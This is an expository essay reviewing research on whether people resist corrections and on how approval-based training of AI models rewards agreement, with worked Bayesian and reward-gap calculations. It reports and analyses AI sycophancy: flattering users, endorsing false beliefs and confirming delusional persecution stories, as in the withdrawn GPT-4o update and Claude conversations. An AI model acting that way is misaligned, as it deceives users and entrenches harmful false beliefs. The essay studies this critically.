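Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tested whether people shift their opinions away from those of someone they disagree with or dislike. In their first experiment, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen gave their opinions on 31 issues on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw only another person's opinion on one issue, guessed how much they would like that person, again from 0 to 100, and gave their own opinion on the issue again. Repeating this with new issues and new people produced 617 exchanges.

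Liking fell by about three points for every ten points of disagreement, though it levelled off when the disagreement was very large. But students moved further towards the other person when their opinions were further apart. The published coefficients imply that students moved an average of about 10 points towards someone 50 points away, and about 17 points towards someone 80 points away.

These figures probably exaggerate the other person's influence. Students with extreme opinions tended to be furthest from everyone else, and their second answers would have moved towards the middle anyway through regression to the mean. The researchers had no group that answered twice without seeing an opinion, so we can't tell how much of the movement was due to regression. A small effect in the opposite direction could also have gone unnoticed.

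In the second experiment, 100 students took part in 850 exchanges. In 470 of these, the researchers tried to make a student dislike their partner by revealing if the partner studied a different subject, had betrayed the student in a game that tests cooperation, or had chosen to send an insulting message. Students moved away from their partner's opinion in 8.7% of these exchanges and 7.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the pairs had also exchanged arguments, the figures were 9.4% and 7.6%.

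However, the attempt to create dislike was not very successful. Average liking was 57 out of 100 in these exchanges and 60 in the others, so most students still felt mildly positive about their partner. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who strongly dislike each other.

Lower liking somewhat reduced how far students moved towards a partner's opinion, but it did not reverse the direction. Based on the coefficients, a student whose partner's opinion was 60 points away would move about 11 points towards it if liking was 54, and about 9 points if liking was 34.

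Takács and colleagues chose issues without a correct answer, so they measured attitudes more than beliefs. They also kept partners anonymous and left out group membership, although the best evidence of real reversals involves group cues. Within those limits, the results fit the idea that people can like someone less for disagreeing and still move towards that person's view. But the students knew only the other person's opinion, and some may have been reasonably guessing from it what that person was like.

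### Reasonably losing trust in a source

A sensible person who hears a surprising denial should usually take it as some evidence both that the claim is less likely to be true than they thought and that the source is less reliable.

Suppose a reader thinks a false claim has an 80% chance of being true and a source has a 70% chance of being reliable. Reliable sources are right 90% of the time, and unreliable ones 50% of the time. The source then denies the claim. The claim may be true or false and the source reliable or unreliable, which gives four possible cases. The probability of each case occurring along with the denial is the chance the reader gave to the claim being true or false, times the chance that the source is of that kind, times the chance that the source would deny the claim in that case.

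| Claim | Source | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | Reliable | 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.10 | 0.056 |
| True | Unreliable | 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 0.120 |
| False | Reliable | 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.90 | 0.126 |
| False | Unreliable | 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 | 0.030 |

These add up to 0.332, the overall chance of a denial. By Bayes' rule, the reader's new belief and new trust are:

*belief in the claim = (0.056 + 0.120) ÷ 0.332 = 0.53*

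*trust in the source = (0.056 + 0.126) ÷ 0.332 = 0.55*

If the source had agreed with the claim instead, belief would have risen to 0.93 and trust to 0.78. The reader therefore trusts the source less when it tells the truth than when it repeats a falsehood. This happens because the reader started with a mistaken belief, and it doesn't require wounded pride or faulty reasoning.

The denial also moves belief by 27 percentage points, twice as far as agreement does, because the reader did not expect it. This matches the 2014 death penalty experiment, in which the reports people rated worst tended to change their beliefs most.

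In this example, a denial lowers trust in the source if the reader thinks the claim is more likely true than false, and raises it otherwise. A reader who starts out 95% sure the claim is true ends up 84% sure, and their trust falls to 0.40. A reader who starts at 40% ends at 16%, and their trust rises slightly to 0.73. This could explain why the crime fact-check lowered the article's ratings among Trump supporters and raised them among Clinton supporters.

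Someone close to undecided should hardly change their trust. If they start with a belief of 55%, their trust would be 0.68 after a denial and 0.72 after agreement. Costello and colleagues studied people in nearly this position when their AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Participants saw the two versions as about equally biased. By contrast, people saw the political chatbots that disagreed with their existing opinions as much more biased than the ones that agreed. But Costello's participants found the AI that argued against the theory less collaborative, which is harder to explain as an inference about reliability.

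Despite its lower ratings, that AI was also more likely to change people's beliefs by a large amount. Belief moved at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Backfire can also be a reasonable response, but only when readers distrust a source so deeply that they expect it to be wrong more often than right. People might feel this way when a city spokesperson denies that a new stadium caused the budget deficit. Suppose a reader thinks a source has only a 30% chance of being reliable, and that unreliable sources are wrong 90% of the time. A denial then raises the reader's belief in the claim from 80% to 89%. With ordinary distrust, readers consider the source uninformative, which only weakens the correction.

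Coppock warns against treating Bayes' rule as a standard of good sense, because it can be applied to any starting beliefs, however absurd. In one of his examples, climate sceptics think that only 5% of studies are high-quality, and that a high-quality study has a 1% chance of finding that climate change is real, while a bad one has a 95% chance. After reading a study that found climate change is real, by Bayes' rule they should put the chance that it is high-quality at about 0.05%. If the study had instead found that climate change is a hoax, they should put that chance at 51%. Their reasoning is consistent, but it makes them very hard to correct.

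### Whether trust has to come first

People who disagree about who is credible can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) gives the example of the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified. In one poll beforehand, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22% were unsure, with 73% of Democrats believing Ford and 74% of Republicans believing Kavanaugh. This may have been a reasonable response to testimony from people they trusted to different degrees, but the public also heard their parties' leaders take sides, so the polls don't isolate the effect of the testimony.

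Freeborn and colleagues argue that persuaders should build agreement on background assumptions before presenting evidence. They analysed 3,051 discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to anyone who changes it. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to win the award, and those that challenged the poster's assumptions were less likely to. Even replies that used logical reasoning and evidence were slightly less likely to win it.

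Evidence may still persuade people despite this result. A language model labelled the tactics, nobody assigned them at random, and people may concede more when they are already close to agreement. Posters also give the award publicly to a particular person, so it may partly reflect how much they liked the reply. In the AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, which measured belief separately, evidence seemed to matter far more than rapport.

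### Answering out of loyalty

Some people may give a message a low rating just to show which side they are on. Researchers call this expressive responding, and it can distort answers about beliefs as well as ratings. Guess and Coppock cite a growing literature in which researchers argue that it explains part of the apparent gap between the parties about facts.

The usual way to test whether people answer sincerely is to pay them for correct answers. But as Coppock points out, payment may only make them try harder, so a better answer does not prove that the earlier one was insincere. Giving people extra time also improves their answers. Ratings are even harder to test because they have no correct answer to pay for.

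Loyalty could explain why Trump supporters called the fact-checked article unfair while accepting what it said about crime. Complaining about the journalist is an easy way to stay on Trump's side. However, Trump's claim was about crime, so the more obvious way to defend him was through the crime question, where his supporters' answers changed most. Loyalty alone therefore explains the pattern only if people feel freer to bend their answers about fairness than about facts, which is possible, but nobody has shown it.

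People also react against disagreement when no researcher is asking for ratings. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Some surely had good reason to push back, and the two sets of conversations differed in topic and other ways. But these users weren't answering a survey, so their pushback is hard to dismiss as a show of loyalty.

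### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations for why ratings fall make different predictions about ratings, so experiments on ratings look more promising than experiments on belief. Measuring belief more carefully won't settle the question. Coppock notes that experimenters can control what people read but cannot directly set their motives or their assumptions about the evidence, and either can explain almost any change in belief. Even Ziva Kunda, whose 1990 essay made the case for motivated reasoning, acknowledged that critics could reinterpret all the evidence for it without mentioning motives.

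Showing people the source's record beforehand could help test whether they rate it lower because they doubt its reliability or because they are annoyed. If they know it was right in 90 of its last 100 fact-checks, one unwelcome answer gives them little reason to doubt its reliability. Their ratings should then barely fall if doubt is the cause, but fall as much as before if annoyance is.

Researchers could also let people find out later that the source was right. In the worked example, the reader's trust falls from 0.70 to 0.55 after the denial. If the reader then learns for certain that the claim was false, trust should rise to 0.126 ÷ (0.126 + 0.030) = 0.81, higher than at the start. Someone who was merely annoyed might stay annoyed and even resent the source more for having been right.

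An experiment could measure annoyance by keeping the facts the same and varying only how politely they are presented. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both the chatbot's manner and how often it agreed, so they cannot say which change lowered its approval. Researchers could test for loyalty by letting participants choose a source to consult before a quiz with cash prizes. People who call a fact-checker unfair but consult it when a prize depends on the answer probably do not think it is unreliable.

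The existing evidence suggests that doubts about reliability and feelings of annoyance or loyalty both lower ratings. Doubts about reliability should mainly affect ratings of accuracy and trust. But the accuracy-first chatbot's ratings fell more for respect than for trust, and the crime fact-check lowered the article's fairness ratings slightly more than its accuracy ratings. These gaps are modest, and people probably do not separate the questions very carefully. Still, the gaps suggest that annoyance or loyalty lowered ratings more than doubts about reliability did.

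### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, offers a theory in which group loyalty actually changes how people think. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but people can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. It may therefore make sense for them to share their group's beliefs, even against a scientific consensus. Kahan calls the reasoning that protects these beliefs identity-protective cognition. Guess and Coppock describe it as something people can do deliberately or without noticing.

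The theory predicts that people will find fault with sources whose conclusions threaten their group. Results from the death penalty experiments, the crime fact-check and the political chatbots all support this, but the explanations above predict it too.

The theory predicts that people will show at least some resistance to changing their beliefs when the facts are unwelcome, and Coppock counts it among the theories that predict backlash. The evidence for resistance is mixed. Conservatives resisted the Iraqi weapons correction even when the test was plainly worded. But the crime fact-check changed Trump supporters' beliefs a lot during an election campaign, when defending their side should have mattered most.

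Before the dialogue, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how many of their friends and family had told them they agreed with the conspiracy theory. Even among those who answered 80 or more, belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group, compared with about 13 points for all participants. The effect was not detectably weaker overall for people with more support, so the smaller figure may be due to chance.

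The evidence therefore supports Kahan's prediction about ratings better than the prediction that beliefs will harden. The theory could still be right, because it also allows for people who simply resist, or who accept a fact and protect their identity in another way, such as by calling the article unfair. The dialogues were also private, and people may be less willing to accept a correction in front of their friends. Costello and colleagues tested what people would say publicly by having participants write mock social media posts, though no participant's friends read them. The AI that argued against conspiracy theories had a large positive effect on these posts, while the one that argued for them had little effect.

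### Simulated users and models of opinion change

AI researchers increasingly test assistants on simulated users, which are usually language models with instructions to act like a person. A simulated user needs separate variables for what it believes and how much it approves of the assistant. A simple version would be:

*change in belief = w × (position of the message − current belief)*

*change in approval = −k × (distance between the message and current belief)*

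If *w* and *k* are both positive, contradicting someone lowers their approval but still moves their belief towards the message, as usually happens with people. A simulator with a single variable for how well the conversation is going cannot reproduce this, because any user it simulates as annoyed is also unpersuaded.

A negative *w* makes every correction backfire. Suppose a simulated user believes a false claim at 80 out of 100, and each correction adds two points. After ten corrections, the user is completely certain of the claim. An assistant tested on such users would do best by never correcting anyone, but only because the designer gave all of them a reaction that is rare in people. Researchers who want to include backfire should give it to a small share of simulated users and base that share on experiments with people.

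Some mathematical models of how opinions spread through a society also assume that people can move away from opinions very different from their own. Modellers often add this assumption because, in the simplest models, people always move towards those they talk to, so everyone eventually agrees, which does not happen in real societies. Takács and colleagues warn against adopting the assumption too readily. Disagreement can last for other reasons, such as the two sides seeing different information.

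Language models do not seem to have a general tendency to hold their positions more firmly when contradicted, and in some studies they are too easy to influence. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models imitate 341 people who rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. Eleven of the models followed the other ratings more closely than the real participants did. The paper cites backfire research as background on human belief, although its own human participants also tended to move towards the people around them.

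In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) looked at beliefs and ratings separately. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Participants also rated how convincing they found each comment. Six language models then tried to predict each person's answers from a profile that included the person's initial view.

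Five of the six models showed no consistent bias in the final views they predicted. But they changed their views more often than people did, by smaller amounts, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The real participants disagreed about which comments were convincing much more than the models did. A simulator can therefore get the average change in opinion roughly right and still predict approval poorly. The models also could not predict a person's final view without that person's actual starting view.

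Models also differ in how they react to being challenged. Huang had several of them write the user's next message in real conversations. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time, whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's view. It mainly objected when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant was agreeing with the user it was playing. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, writing as that user, explained what was wrong with it.

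Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to matching how differently people respond to challenges and endorsements, but they pushed back too often. Pushback doesn't measure belief or approval, since people can argue back and still be persuaded.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models and people about whether a real argument would change someone's mind. The models became harder to persuade when asked to judge another person's reaction instead of playing that person. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models follow Bayes' rule fairly closely by default, but tend to discount weak later evidence that contradicts a strong first impression. Large models can follow other rules for changing beliefs if the prompt describes them, so a simulator may partly reflect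 its designer's theory of persuasion.

None of these studies tested whether simulated users can dislike a correction and still believe it. Researchers could check this by giving simulated Trump supporters the crime article with and without the fact-check, then asking what they believe about crime and how fair they find the article. Models may have learned the published results during training, so it would be more informative to test a new fact-check on simulated users and real people at the same time.

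## How approval training penalises disagreement, and whether that prevents harm

A person who dislikes a correction may still believe it, but approval training uses only their rating of it. Usually nobody records whether their belief changed. How much this distorts a model depends on how often people prefer agreement and how strongly training amplifies their preferences.

### From a preference to a penalty

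A reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

*chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A))*

Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the reward gap that a set of choices implies:

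*reward of A − reward of B = ln(chance of preferring A ÷ chance of preferring B)*

Suppose a user states a false belief, one answer agrees with it, and another corrects it. The answers are otherwise equally good, and raters choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the AI model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* sets out the ideal result, in which training multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A small β lets the model move further in pursuit of reward. (The paper itself uses β for the inverse of this quantity.) With only two possible answers:

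*new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(reward gap ÷ β)*

For a gap of ln(1.5), the multiplier is 1.5 at β = 1, 2.25 at β = 0.5 and about 58 at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the model would agree with the false belief after training.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

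These numbers are illustrative. Real models choose among a vast number of answers, and developers usually stop training well short of the theoretical optimum. But the calculation shows that a mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in a model, and that a model that hardly ever agreed with the mistake to begin with is fairly safe unless the training pressure is strong.

Raters also value accuracy, which favours the correction. Suppose accuracy adds 0.6 to the reward of the correction, while agreement still adds 0.41 to the reward of the other answer. The correction's reward is then about 0.19 higher, and at β = 0.1 training reduces agreement from half of answers to about one in eight. The raters' preference for agreement still does some harm, since without it the model would agree less than 1% of the time, but training has made the model more truthful overall.

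Counting wins can be misleading, because agreeing answers can beat corrections more often and still earn a lower average reward. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of comparisons, but are so bad in the remaining tenth that they win only 1% of the time. They win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is lower because they lose by a much larger margin than they win by. The average reward decides which way the model moves when training pressure is weak, but under strong pressure a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can matter more.

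*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, the researchers generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions, so in those cases the penalty for disagreeing outweighed the reward for accuracy. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The more responses they chose from, the more often the chosen one agreed with the mistake on questions where agreement had scored higher, and the less often it did on the rest.

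### What raters have preferred

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train its models. People had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled how the answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's views. A regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices, with the others held constant.

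Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% implies a reward gap of 0.24, a little over half the gap in the illustration.

The same researchers also took 266 common misconceptions and compared convincing answers that agreed with the user, bare corrections, and corrections that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

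Crowdworkers also compared answers that agreed with a misconception to answers that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were rating answers to someone else's question, so wounded pride is a poor explanation for their mistakes. They could not look anything up and probably could not tell which answer was right, and the agreeing answer was well written. Raters can therefore reward agreement with a falsehood even when they do not mind disagreement.

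Models and training methods have changed a lot since then. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the same Anthropic dataset and two newer ones. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public comparing answers from different models. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, and its creators designed it to capture differences in values. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user.

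| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Agreeing answer's share without ties | Implied reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% | 0.10 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. In the first two datasets, the share is close to the 60% in the illustration, but the answers in these datasets were not equally good. The user was often right, and the more agreeable answer was the better one. For valid factual claims, the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable was about 14 percentage points higher than the share that were less agreeable, in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena.

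The datasets differ most when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships. For these claims, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

One possible reason is who does the rating. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that training becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share a mistaken belief in the question. Chatbot Arena voters are real users, while the crowdworkers behind the Anthropic data only judged answers as if the requests were their own. The large gap on moral claims and the effect of stakes both fit this conjecture. As a claim's stakes rose from low to high, the overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points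 in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in the Anthropic data. This is only weak evidence, though, because the overall preference for agreement is slightly larger in the Anthropic data, and the datasets also differ in their questions and models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. That seems right, but a model trained on many cases in which agreement was justified may learn to agree more generally, including when the user is wrong. The researchers did not train a model on the data to test this.

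### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

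In the two-answer example, accuracy was worth 0.6 and agreement 0.41, and the model agreed with the mistake about one time in eight. If the developer halves the weight on accuracy, agreement is worth about 0.11 more than accuracy, and the same training makes the model agree 74% of the time, even though raters' tastes have not changed.

Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' reaction and later said this was the wrong decision.

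The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no test of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on its own. In its account, OpenAI did not report whether users came to hold more false beliefs.

Anthropic has published evidence on how its users rate conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, lead users to leave moral judgements to the AI, or lead them to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In some of the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude had confirmed elaborate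 stories of persecution.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern appeared in every domain, so it does not just reflect the subjects people talked about. This suggests that low ratings are not a good warning of damage to beliefs, because conversations that risk distorting someone's view of reality would otherwise have had a lower share of thumbs-up ratings.

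These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more challenging reply. The classifier measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality.

Many developers now train on synthetic data based on written principles as well as on human ratings, though Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role. They tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the answers with more potential for harm.

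### How well the penalty targets backfire

The reward formula doesn't measure what a user believes after reading a correction. Two corrections with the same ratings get the same reward, even if one brings a user's belief close to the truth and the other strengthens the false belief. The penalty for disagreement could still prevent harm if people gave their lowest ratings to the corrections that backfired.

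Suppose 100 people with a false belief receive a correction, 60 of them would have preferred an answer that agreed with them, and the correction backfires on two of those 60. Removing the correction for those 60 would prevent two backfires, but the other 58 would lose a correction that did them no harm and probably helped most of them. Even if backfire occurs only among people who dislike a correction, approval training mostly penalises harmless corrections unless more than half of the disliked ones backfire. The experiments make that very unlikely. If most people who disliked a correction came away more convinced of the falsehood, average belief in it would seldom have fallen as it did among Trump supporters who read the crime fact-check.

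This calculation counts every backfire equally. A single backfire could matter more than 58 successful corrections if it pushed someone in a mental health crisis further into a delusion. But training a model to disagree less with everyone is a crude way to protect that person, and it could increase the danger by making the model more likely to confirm the delusion.

Approval training tends to replace a disliked correction with an answer that people like better, rather than with silence, and that answer may endorse the false belief. An AI that argued for conspiracy theories raised belief in them by about as much as an AI that argued against them lowered it. A developer who trains a model to agree with people in order to avoid rare backfires may therefore strengthen false beliefs much more often than corrections would have.

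### Users who leave or lose trust

A correction cannot help someone who has stopped using the assistant. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people were more willing to return to an AI that had taken their side. People who leave may also switch to a chatbot that flatters them more.

The evidence on how people behave is mixed. In the number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths, people who received random sequences skipped the final confidence rating more often than people whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but the share who gave a final guess did not differ significantly between the groups. Naveed and Fain found that people exchanged about as many messages with the accuracy-first chatbot (3.6 per discussion) as with the ordinary one (3.4), although they liked it less. The participants were paid, so they had a reason to stay that ordinary users lack.

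A flattering assistant keeps more users but corrects fewer of their mistakes. If a candid assistant corrects 90% of the false beliefs its users mention, and a flattering one corrects 30%, the candid one would have to lose more than two-thirds of its users before it made fewer corrections than the flattering one. These percentages are invented, but they show that keeping users does limited good if the assistant seldom tells them anything unwelcome.

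Competition may also push developers towards flattery less than people fear. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear increase in sycophancy over time. Their participants also disliked extra flattery. But developers may still have little commercial reason to make models less agreeable.

People who stay may trust the assistant less after a correction, and so learn less from the next one. In the previous section's calculation, a reader who was 80% sure of a false claim ended up 53% sure after a denial, and their trust in the source fell from 0.70 to 0.55. If the same source then denies an unrelated false claim that the reader is also 80% sure of, the reader's confidence in that claim falls to 61%, a drop of 19 points instead of 27.

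If the source agreed with the first claim to build trust, belief in that claim would rise to 93%, and correcting the second claim would then lower belief in it to 48%. The total improvement would be 19 points, compared with 46 for correcting both. Agreeing first is better only if the second claim is much more important than the first, or if one disagreement destroys trust almost completely. Such a large loss of trust seems uncommon, at least with undecided people, who trusted AI slightly more after it argued against a conspiracy theory.

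### When the user is right

When the user is right and the AI is wrong, a penalty on disagreement protects the user's true belief. Without the penalty, the AI could persuade the user of something false. This harm is more common than backfire, since false information persuades people just as true information does.

User ratings carry information about quality. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) analyses about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for practical tasks. Users who finished their task gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.17 out of 5. Three outsiders who rated transcripts from the user's point of view agreed with one another 80% of the time on whether a conversation was good or bad, but with the actual user only 61% of the time. Users may notice things that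 outsiders miss, or their ratings may be less consistent.

Penalising disagreement trains an AI to give way to users. When the two disagree about a fact and exactly one of them is right, this makes the AI more accurate only if the user is right more than half the time. Users are often the more reliable source on their own work, family or home town, but on most matters of public fact, a good current model is probably right more often than the typical user who disputes its answer.

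Naveed and Fain measured how much accuracy a chatbot can lose by giving way to a user. On a test of general knowledge with no pressure from a user, all versions of their chatbot were right about 53 to 54% of the time. On a separate set of questions, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and a version told to put agreement first only 9%. But because the simulated user was always wrong, giving way could only lower a version's score. A version that ignored all objections would have done well on this test but would be frustrating to use.

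Dislike of an answer is evidence that it may be wrong, and a developer should look into it. But the developer cannot tell from a rating whether the answer was wrong or merely unwelcome, and people who hold a false belief are poor judges of whether an answer that contradicts it is correct.

### Tone and discomfort

People may dislike the way an AI disagrees more than the disagreement itself. Penalising rudeness would not harm anyone's beliefs, and developers could teach models to correct people more kindly. Naveed and Fain could not separate dislike of the disagreement from dislike of how it was expressed.

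In one of their experiments on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and warmth separately. Some replies took the participant's side and others did not, and each kind came in a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to how people rated the reply's quality, whether they would return, or how far they thought they were in the right. It did affect trust in the adviser's integrity, where agreement had a smaller advantage when the replies were warm, though this result only just reached significance.

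A warmer tone may therefore make a critic seem more honest, but it does not seem to remove the penalty for disagreeing. The experiment compared only two styles, neither of them rude. Raters would presumably, and rightly, score a sneering correction lower than a polite one.

Explaining a correction may help more than softening it. The Claude 2 reward model strongly preferred agreement to a bare correction, but usually preferred a correction with reasons to agreement. Evidence also accounted for most of the persuasive effect in the AI dialogues about conspiracy theories. A developer can therefore reward explanations and courtesy directly, without making the model less likely to disagree.

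Being contradicted can also be unpleasant, which is a drawback even if it makes someone's beliefs more accurate. A person who has just lost a parent may not need to hear that their account of the illness contains a small mistake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses ChatGPT users' comments about its flattery. Some defended it, including one who argued that validation had clearly helped the mental health of a woman going through a divorce. Another wrote, "I can't tell what's real anymore," and others said that a chatbot loses its credibility when it agrees with every correction.

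Flattery can also cause distress, sometimes later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling. *Who's in Charge?* reports that some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted for them, and one wrote, "it wasn't me".

Discomfort is a good reason to choose carefully when and how to correct someone, and ratings are a reasonable way to measure it. But discomfort and false beliefs are different harms, and a developer who treats them as one cannot decide how much discomfort a more accurate belief is worth. This should depend on the stakes. For example, most people would accept an awkward correction if it kept them from taking a dangerous combination of medicines.

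### Rewarding accuracy directly

To avoid penalising disagreement, a developer has to reward an answer for being right or useful, whether or not it agrees with the user. The most direct method is to check whether the answer is correct. A computer can often do this for mathematics and code, and a person or another model can compare a factual answer with a reliable source.

Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a perfect judge could reduce sycophancy. They instructed an older Claude model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used different judges to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the answers picked by the Claude 2 reward model were still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%, presumably because the model had sometimes written no truthful answer to pick. A better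 reward can therefore reduce sycophancy a great deal, but only by selecting from answers the model already produces.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a smaller change: keep the human ratings, but subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. The paper proves which penalty prevents training from increasing such agreement while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. In the two-answer example, this penalty equals the reward gap of 0.41. It cancels the raters' bias, so the model still agrees 50% of the time, as it did before training.

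The penalty also requires a detector that can recognise both a false claim and agreement with it. Agreement can be subtle, as when an answer accepts a question's assumption without comment. A model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers did not test their own correction, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

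Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not automatically solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained some versions of a small Llama model with judges that followed these instructions, and others with judges that favoured the opposite of each value.

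For all 20 values, the model ended up agreeing inappropriately more often when the judge favoured the value than when it favoured the opposite. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, a modest difference, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a developer could easily write instructions that favour a value, with good intentions, and never notice the effect.

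Checks are hardest to apply where people most want agreement. No reference book can settle who was right in a quarrel between friends.

### Waiting before asking for a rating

People who have just received an answer can only guess how well it will serve them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking people to rate the answer after they have seen the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulate them.

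In the main test, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers choosing among three products, and only the chatbot could see the specifications. A shopper might want a television with 8K resolution, for example. Shoppers scored 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product without the required feature, and above 0 if they bought a suitable one, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable option.

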